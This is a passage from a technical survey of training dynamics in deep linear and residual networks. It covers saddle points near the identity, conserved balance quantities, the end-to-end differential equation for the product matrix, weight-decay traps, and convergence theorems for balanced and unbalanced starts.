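With one layer per shortcut, the zero-weight point is not critical unless the target is the identity. Li and colleagues report that the condition number of the Hessian at this point (the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue in absolute value) grows with the number of layers, whereas with two layers per shortcut it does not depend on depth. They think this explains why one-layer shortcuts had brought no advantage in practice.

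For linear networks, a large Hessian condition number is weak evidence that training will be slow. For example, with L scalar layers 1 + a_j and a target of 1.5, the Hessian at a_j = 0 has one eigenvalue of (L + 1)/2 and L − 1 eigenvalues of 0.5, so its condition number is L + 1. But the gradient lies along the eigenvector with the large eigenvalue, which changes all layers equally. Gradient descent from this start never moves in the other directions, so their small eigenvalues cannot slow it down.

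### One complex number, repeated L times

One landscape with solutions near the identity is small enough to draw. Peyré (2026), in *Training (very) deep ResNets*, presents it and credits the analysis to Raphaël Barboni. All L layers equal the same complex number 1 + z/L, so z is the only parameter. Multiplication by a complex number rotates and scales the plane, so this is a network of 2 × 2 layers of a special kind. If the target is multiplication by c, the loss ½‖P − Φ‖² becomes

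ℓ(z) = |(1 + z/L)^L − c|².

The factor ½ has gone because the squared Frobenius norm of such a matrix is twice the squared modulus of the complex number.

For the quarter-turn target, c = i, the loss is zero when 1 + z/L is one of the L complex L-th roots of i. These global minima are evenly spaced on a circle of radius L around z = −L. At depth 8, each layer of the minimum closest to the identity turns by 11.25 degrees and is at distance 0.196 from the identity. The layers of its two neighbours on the circle turn by −33.75 and 56.25 degrees, at distances 0.58 and 0.94. The layers of the farthest minimum turn by −168.75 degrees and are at distance 1.99, almost as far from the identity as −1 is.

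Only some of these minima are identity-like. Each minimum splits a quarter-turn plus k full turns into L equal steps. For a fixed k, the distance from the identity shrinks like 1/L, but for minima on the far side of the circle, k grows in proportion to L and the distance does not shrink. With the constant C = 10, for example, only three minima count as identity-like at large depth, however many there are in total.

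The gradient of ℓ is zero only if the product equals c or if the derivative of the product, (1 + z/L)^{L−1}, is zero. The second case gives a single point, z = −L, at the centre of the circle, where every layer is zero and the loss is 1. With u = 1 + z/L, the loss is

1 − 2 Re(c̄u^L) + |u|^{2L},

where c̄ is the complex conjugate of c. Going once around the centre, one crosses L valleys and L ridges. For L = 2 this is an ordinary saddle. For L ≥ 3 the Hessian at the centre is zero. Peyré's drawing for depth 8 has eight minima around the flat saddle at −8.

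As depth increases, the flat part grows and also takes up a larger fraction of the circle's radius. At depth 8, the loss differs from 1 by less than 0.01 over the inner half of the radius. At depth 100, it differs from 1 by less than 0.0001 over the inner nine-tenths.

Gradient flow in z moves the product (1 + z/L)^L along a straight line towards c. Starting from z = 0, the product begins at 1. For c = i, the line stays away from zero and the flow ends at the minimum with the smallest rotation. For c = −1, the line passes through zero, so z converges to the saddle. This is the same failure as on Φ = −I. It also occurs when separate layers of this form start equal, because they stay equal.

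### Why training can still be slow

As L grows, (1 + z/L)^L approaches e^z. The saddle at −L moves to infinity, and since the derivative of e^z is never zero, the limiting loss |e^z − c|² has no critical points other than global minima. Yet for c = −1, gradient flow from z = 0 moves left along the real axis forever, and the loss never falls below 1. Results about critical points don't cover this region, where the gradient is tiny but not zero.

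At finite depth, adding layers can lengthen training. For example, if L scalar weights start at 0.1 and follow gradient flow with target 1, they take about 3 units of time to reach 0.9 when L = 2 and about 12.5 million when L = 10. The theorem on local minima applies to both networks. Later sections cover how training moves between saddles and when its duration grows exponentially with depth.

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, note that guarantees of escaping saddles in polynomial time cover only strict saddles. In 50 runs by Lejay and colleagues on networks with two layers and a hidden width of 200, gradient descent never reached a critical point other than a minimum. All saddles of such networks are strict, so their experiments do not test escape from non-strict saddles.

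Furman and colleagues also prove that a network can have a favourable loss landscape and still be impossible to train quickly. They study tree tensor networks, which generalise deep linear networks by arranging the layers in a tree. Each node applies a map that is linear in each of its inputs separately, so the whole network can compute nonlinear functions. For every target that the network can represent, any local minimum with the smallest possible weight norm for its function is global. From every non-optimal point, there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never increases. Furman and colleagues checked the main theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

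These networks can nevertheless represent parity functions, which indicate whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. No gradient descent method can learn the whole class of parity functions in polynomially many steps. Furman and colleagues trace the difficulty to flat saddles. For the parity of n bits, they find a saddle of order at least n/2 at a half-learned solution.

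In deep linear networks, the order of the saddles depends mainly on depth, and no target is hard in this sense. Slow training usually results from the network's depth and starting point, and a different starting point can fix it.

### Weight decay can create a bad minimum

The theorems above are about the plain loss, but training often includes weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Ziyin, Li and Meng, in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (2022), show that this penalty can create a bad local minimum where the plain loss has none. They study networks with a single output and any depth and width, and allow random noise in the hidden layers.

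For L scalar weights with target 1, the penalised loss is

½(1 − w_1 ⋯ w_L)² + (γ/2)(w_1² + ⋯ + w_L²).

With two weights, the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues γ + 1 and γ − 1. The origin remains a saddle while γ is below 1 and becomes the global minimum for stronger penalties. With three or more weights, the plain loss contributes nothing to the Hessian at the origin, so all the eigenvalues equal γ, and any positive penalty makes the origin a local minimum. Ziyin and colleagues prove that this happens in all their networks with at least two hidden layers (L ≥ 3). They also give conditions under which the global minimum lies elsewhere.

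Even a weak penalty can shrink a deep network's weights to zero when they start far from zero. With γ = 0.01 and three equal weights, this happens if the weights start below about 0.01. With ten equal weights, the threshold is about 0.56. Ten weights that start at 0.5 therefore shrink to zero, where the loss is 0.5, although there is a minimum near w = 1 with a loss of about 0.05.

Standard random starts can also fall into such a trap. Ziyin and colleagues point out that common schemes start roughly 1/√width from the origin, and that the basin around zero can be wider than this when inputs and outputs are only weakly correlated. When they increased the weight decay on ResNet18, a nonlinear residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 images, it eventually did no better than a trivial model, whereas a linear regressor never dropped to that level.

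Whether there is a trap at W_j = 0 depends on which parameters the penalty shrinks. If the trainable weights are the entries of A_j = W_j − I, weight decay pulls each layer towards the identity. The gradient of the penalty at W_j = 0 is then −γI for every layer, so this point is no longer critical.

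## Balanced layers and the equation they give for the product

The critical points of the loss show where training can stop, but not where it goes from a given starting point. Gradient flow keeps certain functions of the weights constant, so their initial values restrict the path the weights can take. When these values are all zero, the end-to-end matrix P follows a differential equation that doesn't involve the individual layers.

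### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

In the two-number example, v² − w² stays constant. With matrices, there is one conserved matrix for each pair of adjacent layers,

D_j = W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ.

To see why, write H_j for the gradient ∂ℓ/∂W_j. Multiplying H_{j+1} by W_{j+1}ᵀ from the left gives the same matrix as multiplying H_j by W_jᵀ from the right:

W_{j+1}ᵀH_{j+1} = (W_L ⋯ W_{j+1})ᵀ (P − Φ) (W_j ⋯ W_1)ᵀ = H_jW_jᵀ.

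Under gradient flow, dW_j/dt = −H_j, where H_j is the gradient of the loss with respect to W_j. Because the loss depends on the weights only through their product, W_{j+1}ᵀH_{j+1} = H_jW_jᵀ. Adding the transpose to each side shows that W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} and W_jW_jᵀ have the same time derivative, so their difference D_j stays constant.

The proof does not depend on the squared loss, and Cohen and Razin state the law for general loss functions of P. Du, Hu and Lee show in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that the law holds for any two consecutive layers with no activation function between them, even if the rest of the network is nonlinear.

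Each diagonal entry of D_j is the sum of the squared weights leaving one hidden unit minus the sum of the squared weights entering it. The layers are balanced if every D_j is zero. Furman and colleagues prove that balanced weights have the smallest sum of squares among all weights that compute the same function.

Weight decay makes the layers more balanced over time. With a penalty of μ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, the gradient terms from the plain loss still cancel in the derivative of D_j, as *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes. Only the penalty contributes, so D_j shrinks like e^{−2μt}.

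### What finite steps change

Gradient descent replaces W_j with W_j − ηH_j. The terms proportional to η cancel as before, but one step still changes D_j by

η²(H_{j+1}ᵀH_{j+1} − H_jH_jᵀ).

For two numbers v and w whose product has target 1, each gradient descent step of size η multiplies v² − w² by 1 − η²(1 − vw)². Small finite steps therefore shrink this imbalance. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) describes this as a systematic drift towards flatter minima, because the sharpness v² + w² at a minimum is lowest when the two numbers have equal size.

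This tendency does not hold in general for matrices, and finite steps can unbalance layers that start balanced. Suppose all layers start at the identity and the target is the shear with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The first step changes every D_j from zero to η² diag(−1, 1), whose diagonal entries have magnitude 0.0001 for a learning rate of 0.01.

A fixed length of training time takes about 1/η steps, so the total drift is of order η. Du and colleagues limit the drift further with a learning rate that decays faster than 1/√t, which keeps the sum of the squared rates finite. For two layers and a low-rank target, they prove that gradient descent with this decaying rate, started from small random weights, gets within any chosen error of the target with high probability.

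The law can fail more seriously at large learning rates. Gradient descent often reaches the edge of stability, where the sharpness stays around 2/η and the weights oscillate. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026) finds that the averaged path in this regime can break the conservation laws, even for scalar networks. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) points out that the law also fails in general for optimisers not based on the ordinary Euclidean gradient.

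### Which starts are balanced

The exact identity start is balanced, because both terms of D_j are I.

Layers initialized near zero are approximately balanced. If the weights have standard deviation s, the entries of D_j are of order s². Arora, Golowich and colleagues bound the probability of a large imbalance. For example, with three 32 × 32 layers and s = 0.001, every D_j has Frobenius norm at most 0.01 with probability at least 0.99.

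At first, this imbalance is no smaller than the squares of the weights. It becomes small relative to them only as the weights grow while D_j stays constant. Arora, Golowich and colleagues measured the imbalance throughout training in a three-layer network that started with s = 0.001, and found that the layers stayed approximately balanced.

A near-identity start with random A_j is less balanced than a near-zero start with random entries of the same size. To first order, D_j is now

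A_{j+1} + A_{j+1}ᵀ − A_j − A_jᵀ,

so the imbalance is proportional to the noise and not to its square. With Marion and Chizat's noise, which is of order 1/√L, the imbalance between neighbouring layers is also of order 1/√L.

### The equation for the end-to-end matrix

By the product rule, dP/dt is a sum with one term for each layer. Layer j contributes

−(W_L ⋯ W_{j+1})(W_L ⋯ W_{j+1})ᵀ (P − Φ) (W_{j−1} ⋯ W_1)ᵀ(W_{j−1} ⋯ W_1).

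The other layers appear twice. They scale the gradient that layer j receives, and they also scale the effect of its movement on P.

Balance makes it possible to write these products in terms of P. Since W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ = W_LᵀW_L, the top two layers satisfy

W_LW_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀW_Lᵀ = W_LW_LᵀW_LW_Lᵀ = (W_LW_Lᵀ)².

Continuing downwards, the product of the top k layers times its own transpose is (W_LW_Lᵀ)^k. For k = L this product is PPᵀ, so W_LW_Lᵀ = (PPᵀ)^{1/L}. The same argument from the input side gives W_1ᵀW_1 = (PᵀP)^{1/L}. Substituting both, we get

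dP/dt = −Σ_{j=1}^{L} (PPᵀ)^{(L−j)/L} (P − Φ) (PᵀP)^{(j−1)/L}.

*On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (Arora, Cohen and Hazan, 2018) derives this equation for a general loss, with the gradient with respect to P in place of P − Φ. The right-hand side contains the depth but not the individual layers or the hidden widths. For L = 1, the equation is ordinary gradient flow on a single matrix.

For L > 1, the powers of P rescale the error. Take a left singular vector u_r and a right singular vector v_q of P, with singular values σ_r and σ_q. The equation multiplies the part of the error along u_rv_qᵀ by

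Σ_{j=1}^{L} σ_r^{2(L−j)/L} σ_q^{2(j−1)/L}.

P therefore moves faster in directions where it is already large. Arora, Cohen and Hazan interpret this as a kind of momentum, because when P starts near zero, its current value is roughly the sum of all its movement so far. They prove that for a network with a single output and three or more layers, training a single matrix instead could not produce the same motion, whatever penalty was added to the loss.

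They also compared the equation with real training on a regression task with 2,565 examples and 128 input features. The loss curves of networks with two and three layers closely matched those of a single matrix updated by a discrete version of the equation. Changing the hidden width from 1 to 100 made little difference.

### One singular value at a time

The equation simplifies when P and Φ have the same singular vectors. All the matrices are then diagonal in the same bases and stay so, and each singular value σ of P moves independently towards the corresponding singular value s of Φ:

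dσ/dt = Lσ^{2−2/L}(s − σ).

The factor s − σ is the remaining error. The power of σ comes from the other L − 1 layers, each of which has the singular value σ^{1/L}. Together they contribute a factor of σ^{1−1/L} to a layer's gradient, then multiply the layer's change by the same factor when it passes through them. The factor L appears because all L layers change at once. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) omits this factor because it divides the loss by the depth.

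The table shows the speed factor Lσ^{2−2/L}.

| Depth L | σ = 0.01 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 10 | 121 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 100 | 1,556 |

For the same small σ = 0.01, a 100-layer network is faster than a 10-layer one. Very deep networks are slow from a near-zero start mainly because σ starts small. Ten layers that each start at 0.1 give σ = 10⁻¹⁰ and a speed factor of 10⁻¹⁷. This small factor causes the long plateaus covered in a later section.

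If the singular vectors do not match, they rotate during training. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) shows that the rate at which each singular value changes still scales with σ^{2−2/L}. For whitened data, uᵀΦv replaces s, where u and v are the current singular vectors.

With two or more layers, the exponent 2 − 2/L is at least 1, so a singular value that falls towards zero slows down at least in proportion to its size and cannot reach zero in finite time. A product P that starts invertible therefore stays invertible, as *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) notes, and its determinant keeps its sign. The identity has a positive determinant, so balanced gradient flow that starts there cannot reach any target with a negative determinant.

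A positive determinant does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches the target either. When the target is the half-turn −I and the layers start at the identity, the equation holds with s = −1. Each σ falls from 1 towards −1 but gets stuck at zero, the failure described earlier.

### Close to a rotation, but not always to the identity

Balance determines how strongly each layer stretches its input. Adjacent layers have the same singular values, and the left singular vectors of one layer can serve as the right singular vectors of the next. Square balanced layers therefore have the form

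W_j = U_j S U_{j−1}ᵀ,

where U_0, ..., U_L are orthogonal and S is the same diagonal matrix in every layer. Their product is U_L S^L U_0ᵀ, so the entries of S are σ^{1/L} for the singular values σ of P. If P is invertible, they all tend to 1 as the depth grows.

Each layer is then close to the orthogonal matrix U_jU_{j−1}ᵀ, which is a rotation or a reflection. For the layer to be close to the identity, U_j must also be close to U_{j−1}. The matrices U_1, ..., U_{L−1} are the hidden bases, the axes along which the layers stretch the signal between input and output. They cancel in the product, so the network can fit the target even if consecutive bases are not close to each other.

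For diag(4, 1/4) at depth 10, S is diag(1.149, 0.871). The table gives four balanced networks that all fit this target exactly.

| Hidden bases | Distance of each layer from I, L = 10 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every layer | 0.149 | 0.014 |
| Turning steadily, one full turn over all layers | 0.760 | 0.077 |
| Turned by 90 degrees after every other layer | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Turned by 180 degrees after every other layer | 2.15 | 2.01 |

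In all four networks, every layer is within 0.149 of a rotation at depth 10 and within 0.014 at depth 100. Only the first two networks have layers that become close to the identity as the depth grows.

Two networks can have exactly the same loss curve even though one ends with layers near the identity and the other with layers far from it. Suppose one network starts with every layer at the identity, and the other with layers that alternate between a quarter-turn and its inverse. Both products equal I and both starts are balanced, so P follows the same path to diag(4, 1/4). The two starts differ only by orthogonal changes of basis, which gradient flow preserves. The first network's layers therefore finish at distance 0.149 from the identity, and the second's at 1.56.

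Every target with a positive determinant has at least one balanced identity-like solution. The earlier construction with layers Q^{j/L}S^{1/L}Q^{−(j−1)/L} is an example, because W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} and W_jW_jᵀ both equal Q^{j/L}S^{2/L}Q^{−j/L}. However, balanced layers need not be close to the identity.

P must also be invertible, because if it has a singular value of zero, so does every balanced layer, at any depth. But if P has a singular value of one millionth, the corresponding singular value of each layer is 0.25 at depth 10 and 0.87 at depth 100.

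### A convergence theorem for balanced starts

Arora, Golowich and colleagues use balance to prove that gradient descent reaches a global minimum at any depth, provided the product starts close enough to the target. They express closeness by a deficiency margin, a number c > 0 such that

‖P(0) − Φ‖ ≤ σ_min(Φ) − c.

The norm is the Frobenius norm, and σ_min is the smallest singular value. Any matrix at least as close to Φ as P(0) then has no singular value below c.

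For gradient flow from exactly balanced layers, the proof is short. The end-to-end equation multiplies every part of the error by at least σ_min(P)^{2−2/L}. The loss therefore falls, so P never gets farther from Φ than it was at the start. This keeps σ_min(P) at or above c, which gives

dℓ/dt ≤ −2c^{2−2/L} ℓ,

with the constant part of the loss dropped. The loss shrinks at a linear rate.

The full theorem allows finite steps and a small imbalance. It requires

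‖D_j‖ ≤ c² / (256 L³ ‖Φ‖^{2−2/L}) for every j, and η ≤ c^{4−2/L} / (6144 L³ ‖Φ‖^{6−4/L}).

The loss is then at most ε after log(ℓ(0)/ε)/(ηc^{2−2/L}) steps. Finite steps increase the imbalance, but under these conditions it never exceeds twice the limit on its starting value.

The theorem permits only tiny learning rates. For the target diag(1.2, 1.1) and ten layers initialized at the identity, c is 0.876 and the largest permitted rate is about 6 × 10⁻⁹. At that rate, the theorem guarantees a hundredfold reduction in loss after about 900 million steps. The sharpness at the balanced solution is only about 14, so gradient descent is stable near it for learning rates up to about 0.14. The theorem is useful for establishing linear convergence, but its step counts are far too pessimistic to use as estimates.

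When gradient descent starts at the identity, any target within 0.5 of the identity has a positive margin. The corresponding result of Bartlett and colleagues requires a distance of at most 1/(10e), about 0.037. Gradient descent may still succeed for targets farther away. Bartlett and colleagues prove that it reaches every symmetric target with positive eigenvalues, including diag(4, 1/4). That target is 3.09 from the identity and has σ_min = 0.25, so it has no margin.

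Near-zero starts rarely have a margin either. When P is almost zero, its distance from Φ is about ‖Φ‖. If the network has at least two inputs and two outputs, ‖Φ‖ is at least √2 times σ_min(Φ), so there is no margin. With a single output, ‖Φ‖ equals σ_min(Φ), and a small random P has a margin if it points even slightly towards Φ. This happens with probability close to one half.

Arora, Golowich and colleagues propose drawing a random end-to-end matrix and dividing it evenly among the layers, so that the layers start exactly balanced. They tested this on the same regression data as Arora, Cohen and Hazan. When they drew each layer independently, an eight-layer network converged in reasonable time only for a narrow range of standard deviations, and outside that range it often failed to converge within a million steps. With the balanced start, three-layer and eight-layer networks both converged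 quickly at almost every standard deviation they tried.

### How training fails without the conditions

Arora, Golowich and colleagues also construct examples where gradient descent fails when one of the two conditions is missing. For the case without the margin, they adapt an example from Bartlett and colleagues in which gradient descent starts at the identity and the target is symmetric with a negative eigenvalue −λ. They choose an even depth. All layers stay equal and symmetric, so the eigenvalues of P are even powers of real numbers and cannot be negative. The loss therefore never falls below ½λ², even if the learning rate is large enough to move a layer's eigenvalue across zero.

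Scalar layers are unbalanced when half of them are very large and the other half very small. For example, with two layers and target 1, starting weights of 90 and 0.009 have the product 0.81, which is close to the target. A gradient step with learning rate 0.1 moves the small weight to 1.72, which raises the product to 155. The next step takes the weights to about 64 and −1,382, and they keep growing in magnitude.

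This second failure depends on the learning rate. Gradient flow from (90, 0.009) converges, and so does gradient descent with a learning rate well below 2/8,100, the stability limit near the solution. But for any fixed learning rate, a sufficiently unbalanced start makes training diverge.

### Relaxed balance

Imbalance also has a benefit, which is easiest to see with two numbers a and b. Their product z = ab changes at a speed proportional to a² + b². Peyré (2026), in *Intrinsic dynamics of overparameterized dynamics*, compares (1, 1) with (2, ½). Both have the product 1, but the speed factors are 2 and 17/4. To predict the speed from z, one also needs the conserved number λ = a² − b². Since (a² + b²)² = λ² + 4z², the equation for target s is

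dz/dt = √(λ² + 4z²) (s − z).

When λ = 0, this is the balanced equation for L = 2. For any other λ, the speed factor at z = 0 is |λ|, so the plateau at zero disappears and z can change sign. This is why gradient flow from (1, 0) could reach the target −1 in the earlier example.

Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, extend this to matrices. Their relaxed balance condition is

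W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ = λ_jI,

so the imbalance may differ from zero but must be the same in every hidden direction. For two layers, let X = W_2W_2ᵀ. The condition gives

PPᵀ = W_2(W_2ᵀW_2 − λI)W_2ᵀ = X² − λX.

If the layers are square and invertible, each singular value σ of P then determines an eigenvalue of X, ½(λ + √(λ² + 4σ²)). Reversing the sign of λ gives the eigenvalues of W_1ᵀW_1. X and W_1ᵀW_1 together determine dP/dt, so P again follows its own differential equation. For L square layers, the quadratic equation for each eigenvalue becomes a polynomial equation of degree L. Only one of its solutions is compatible with the layers, so P still follows its own differential equation.

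Wu and colleagues start with identity layers and a zero output matrix. This start satisfies this condition when the output matrix is square, with every λ_j equal to zero except the last, which is −1.

Relaxed balance is nearly necessary for two layers. Marcotte and colleagues consider full-rank layers whose hidden width is at most the larger of the input and output dimensions. They prove that without relaxed balance, no single equation in P and the conserved quantities describes training for every loss in a broad class. The question is open for wider hidden layers, except that with one input and one output, every initialization gives such an equation.

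They also take the limit of infinitely many layers of the form I + A_t/L, where t runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. The conserved quantity becomes

dA_t/dt + (dA_t/dt)ᵀ + A_tᵀA_t − A_tA_tᵀ.

This is zero whenever A_t is constant in depth and either symmetric or antisymmetric. The layers are therefore balanced if every layer applies the same small stretch or the same small rotation.

### A global theorem for two unbalanced layers

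Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, turn the benefit of imbalance into a convergence theorem for every target. For two layers, the product moves according to

dP/dt = −W_2W_2ᵀ(P − Φ) − (P − Φ)W_1ᵀW_1.

Training can get stuck only if both W_2W_2ᵀ and W_1ᵀW_1 become small in some direction, so the proof has to bound them from below.

Stack W_1ᵀ on top of W_2 to form a matrix K. Each column of K then holds the weights that enter and leave one hidden unit. Let Σ = KKᵀ. The diagonal blocks of Σ are W_1ᵀW_1 and W_2W_2ᵀ, and an off-diagonal block is P. Its size depends only on the numbers of inputs and outputs. If the n hidden units have independent weights with variance σ²/n, Σ is close to σ²I for large n. (Here σ is a standard deviation and not a singular value.)

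Let J be the diagonal matrix with 1 for each input and −1 for each output. The theorem uses two margins:

- a₊, the largest number a for which Σ − aJ has no negative eigenvalue
- a₋, the largest number a for which Σ + aJ has no negative eigenvalue

Gradient flow conserves both. Peyré (2026), in *Mean field conservation laws*, gives a short proof. At time t, K equals M(t)K(0) for a matrix M(t) that satisfies MJMᵀ = J. Therefore

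Σ(t) − aJ = M(Σ(0) − aJ)Mᵀ,

and multiplying by M and Mᵀ in this way cannot create a negative eigenvalue. The diagonal blocks then show that W_1ᵀW_1 has no eigenvalue below a₊ and W_2W_2ᵀ has none below a₋, throughout training.

The sum g = a₊ + a₋ is a gap in the spectrum of JΣ, which gradient flow also conserves. If g is positive, the excess of the loss over its minimum falls at least as fast as

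e^{−2κgt}.

The squared norm of the loss's gradient with respect to P must be at least 2κ times the excess loss. For the squared loss on whitened data, κ is 1. If Σ starts at σ²I, both margins equal σ² and the rate is 4σ²κ. The target's determinant and its distance from the start do not matter.

The other theorems in this section assume exact or approximate balance, but here exact balance gives a gap of zero. When two square layers both start at the identity, all four blocks of Σ are I and both margins are zero, which is consistent with the failure on the half-turn. If the second layer starts at zero instead, Σ is diag(I, 0) and the gap is 1, which guarantees a rate of e^{−2t}. Wu and colleagues proved the same rate for deeper networks from the corresponding start.

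Random layers have a positive gap only if the network is wide enough. Zhang and Peyré show that a width proportional to the number of inputs plus the number of outputs preserves most of the rate with high probability. If one layer starts at zero, the smaller of those two numbers is enough. With square layers, the gap is positive only when D_1 is positive definite or negative definite, which is unlikely for large layers drawn independently at the same scale.

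The theorem also holds for gradient descent with sufficiently small steps. For whitened data, Σ starting at I and an initial excess loss of 1, the permitted learning rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. For deeper residual networks, the argument requires an additional bound on the layers during training, which the gap does not provide.

A network with zero gap can be stuck from the start even if its layers are strongly unbalanced. In Zhang and Peyré's counterexample, Σ is diag(1, 0, 1, 0) and the target is diag(0, 1). Two hidden units are enough. The first receives the first input but has no connection to the output, while the second receives no input but is connected to the first output. The product is zero, and the loss is ½. Only a connection from the second input to the second output would reduce the loss, but neither is connected to a hidden unit, so every gradient is zero. D_1 is diag(−1, 1), so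 neither hidden unit is balanced, but the imbalance lies entirely in directions where the target is zero.

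## Training that starts near the identity

When every layer starts exactly at the identity, gradient descent finds identity-like solutions for some targets and never reaches a global minimum for others. It succeeds for symmetric targets whose eigenvalues are all positive and fails for those with a negative eigenvalue. For rotations of the plane, it succeeds at every angle below 180 degrees and fails at 180. Starting one layer at zero instead, or adding suitable fixed matrices at the two ends of the network, makes every target reachable, but starting a layer at zero leads to a solution that is no longer identity-like.

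### Targets close to the identity

Bartlett and colleagues prove that gradient descent starting at the identity converges if the initial loss is below a constant. Near the identity the gradient is steep, so the loss falls quickly, but every step also moves the layers away from the region where this holds. The proof has to show that the loss falls far enough before the layers leave that region.

Let R be the largest distance from the identity that any layer has reached so far. One step with learning rate η moves a layer by at most

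η(1 + R)^L √(2ℓ).

While R is at most 0.2/L, the factor (1 + R)^L stays below e^{0.2}, or about 1.22. All L layers reduce the loss at once, so the loss decays at a rate proportional to L, and each layer's total movement is proportional to 1/L. If the Frobenius distance between Φ and the identity is at most 1/(10e), or about 0.037, no layer gets farther than 0.2/L from the identity, so the solution is identity-like with C = 0.2.

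At the largest learning rate that this proof allows, reducing the loss a hundredfold takes about 34d⁵ steps for d × d layers, at any depth. That is about 1,100 steps for 2 × 2 layers and 3.4 × 10¹¹ for 100 × 100 layers. The factor d⁵ comes from a loose bound on the Hessian. A theorem by Zou and colleagues, applied to the same starting point, avoids this factor. For targets within 0.056 of the identity, it guarantees the same reduction after 34 steps, at any dimension and depth.

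No theorem of this kind can cover all targets at distances much above 1. The target diag(−λ, 1) is at distance 1 + λ from the identity, and gradient descent fails on it for every λ > 0, at least with small steps.

### Symmetric targets with positive eigenvalues

For a symmetric target with positive eigenvalues, distance from the identity doesn't matter. The gradient at the identity is I − Φ for every layer, so after one step all layers are still equal, and they have the same eigenvectors as Φ. Products and sums of such matrices keep these eigenvectors, so the same is true after every later step. Training therefore splits into separate problems, one for each eigenvalue z of Φ. If w is the corresponding eigenvalue of each layer, one step changes it to

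w − ηw^{L−1}(w^L − z).

The eigenvalue starts at 1 and moves towards z^{1/L}. Bartlett and colleagues show that it never overshoots if η is at most 1/(L(1 + ‖Φ‖²)), where ‖Φ‖ is the spectral norm. The layers are therefore never farther from the identity than they are at the solution, where each layer is the L-th root of Φ. This is the solution constructed in the existence proof for such targets.

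When the smallest eigenvalue γ is below 1, it limits how fast gradient descent converges. The proof guarantees that each step multiplies the distance between w and z^{1/L} by at most 1 − ηLγ². For diag(4, 1/4) and ten layers, the largest permitted learning rate is about 0.0059, and each step removes at least 0.37% of the remaining distance. Near the solution, each step actually removes about 0.49% for the eigenvalue 1/4, so the bound is fairly accurate here.

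### Why a negative eigenvalue stalls

The same splitting explains the failure. Suppose Φ is symmetric and has an eigenvalue −λ. The layers still share the eigenvectors of Φ, so the corresponding eigenvalue w of each layer stays real. Under gradient flow it follows

dw/dt = −w^{L−1}(w^L + λ).

The value w starts at 1 and falls. To make the eigenvalue w^L of P negative, w would have to pass through zero, but the factor w^{L−1} in its gradient shrinks as w approaches zero, so w slows down and never crosses. With ten layers and λ = 1, w is still about 0.33 after 1,000 units of time and about 0.14 after a million. The loss settles much sooner, because 0.33¹⁰ is already only about 0.00001, and it never falls below ½λ².

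Large steps can move w past zero, but this helps only at odd depth, because even powers of w are never negative. With three layers, the target −I and a learning rate of 0.6, the first step takes w from 1 to −0.2, and w then converges to −1. This solution is a global minimum, but every layer is −I, at distance 2 from the identity.

Bartlett and colleagues also tried two ways of keeping the layers near the identity. One adds a penalty proportional to Σ‖W_j − I‖², and the other moves each layer back to within a fixed distance of I after every step. Both preserve the shared eigenvectors, so at even depth the loss still cannot fall below ½λ². For the second variant, this is true at any depth if the fixed distance is at most 1. The loss stays high even for one of their examples, diag(−λ, −λ, 1, ..., 1), which has solutions with layers near the identity, where the penalty is small.

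### An algorithm for non-symmetric targets

A symmetric matrix has only positive eigenvalues exactly when it turns every nonzero vector by less than 90 degrees. Non-symmetric matrices can also meet this second condition, which can be written as uᵀΦu > 0 for every unit vector u. Rotations by less than 90 degrees satisfy it. For targets with uᵀΦu > γ > 0, Bartlett and colleagues prove convergence for a modified algorithm, which they call power projection.

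It starts every layer at γ^{1/L}I and repeats three operations:

- It takes an ordinary gradient step on all layers.
- It replaces P with the nearest matrix that satisfies uᵀPu ≥ γ for every unit vector u.
- It divides the new P evenly among the layers, with the construction Q^{j/L}S^{1/L}Q^{−(j−1)/L} described earlier.

The second operation cannot raise the loss, because the permitted matrices form a convex set that contains Φ. It also keeps every singular value of P at γ or above, so the gradient stays steep. The number of steps is at most of order

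(d⁵‖Φ‖_F²/γ²) log(‖Φ‖_F²/ε),

where ε is the desired loss and ‖Φ‖_F the Frobenius norm. The depth does not appear. The layers converge to an identity-like solution in which each layer turns by less than 90/L degrees in any plane.

This algorithm differs considerably from ordinary training because it recomputes all layers from their product after every step, and the user has to choose a suitable γ in advance. Bartlett and colleagues present it as a tractable substitute for penalties that encourage positivity and balance. For rotations of the plane, gradient flow succeeds without such modifications.

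### Rotations, solved exactly

We can again represent each layer that rotates and scales the plane by a complex number. Transposing the layer conjugates this number. If the target and the initial layers have this form, all the gradients do too, and the layers keep this form throughout training.

Let the target be a rotation by θ, which corresponds to c = e^{iθ}, and start every layer at 1. The layers stay equal. Write w for their common value and p = w^L for the product. Gradient flow gives

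dw/dt = −w̄^{L−1}(p − c),

where w̄ is the conjugate of w. Since dp/dt = Lw^{L−1} dw/dt, the product follows

dp/dt = −L|p|^{2−2/L}(p − c).

The factor in front of p − c is a real number, so p moves in a straight line from 1 to e^{iθ}. Depth affects only its speed. Peyré finds the same straight line when one shared parameter determines all the layers.

For θ below 180 degrees, the closest the line comes to zero is cos(θ/2). The speed factor therefore never reaches zero, and p reaches the target. Each layer is the L-th root of p that starts at 1, so it ends as a rotation by θ/L, as in the equal-step solutions described earlier. A target of 270 degrees is the same matrix as a target of −90 degrees, and the flow follows the shorter rotation, −90 degrees.

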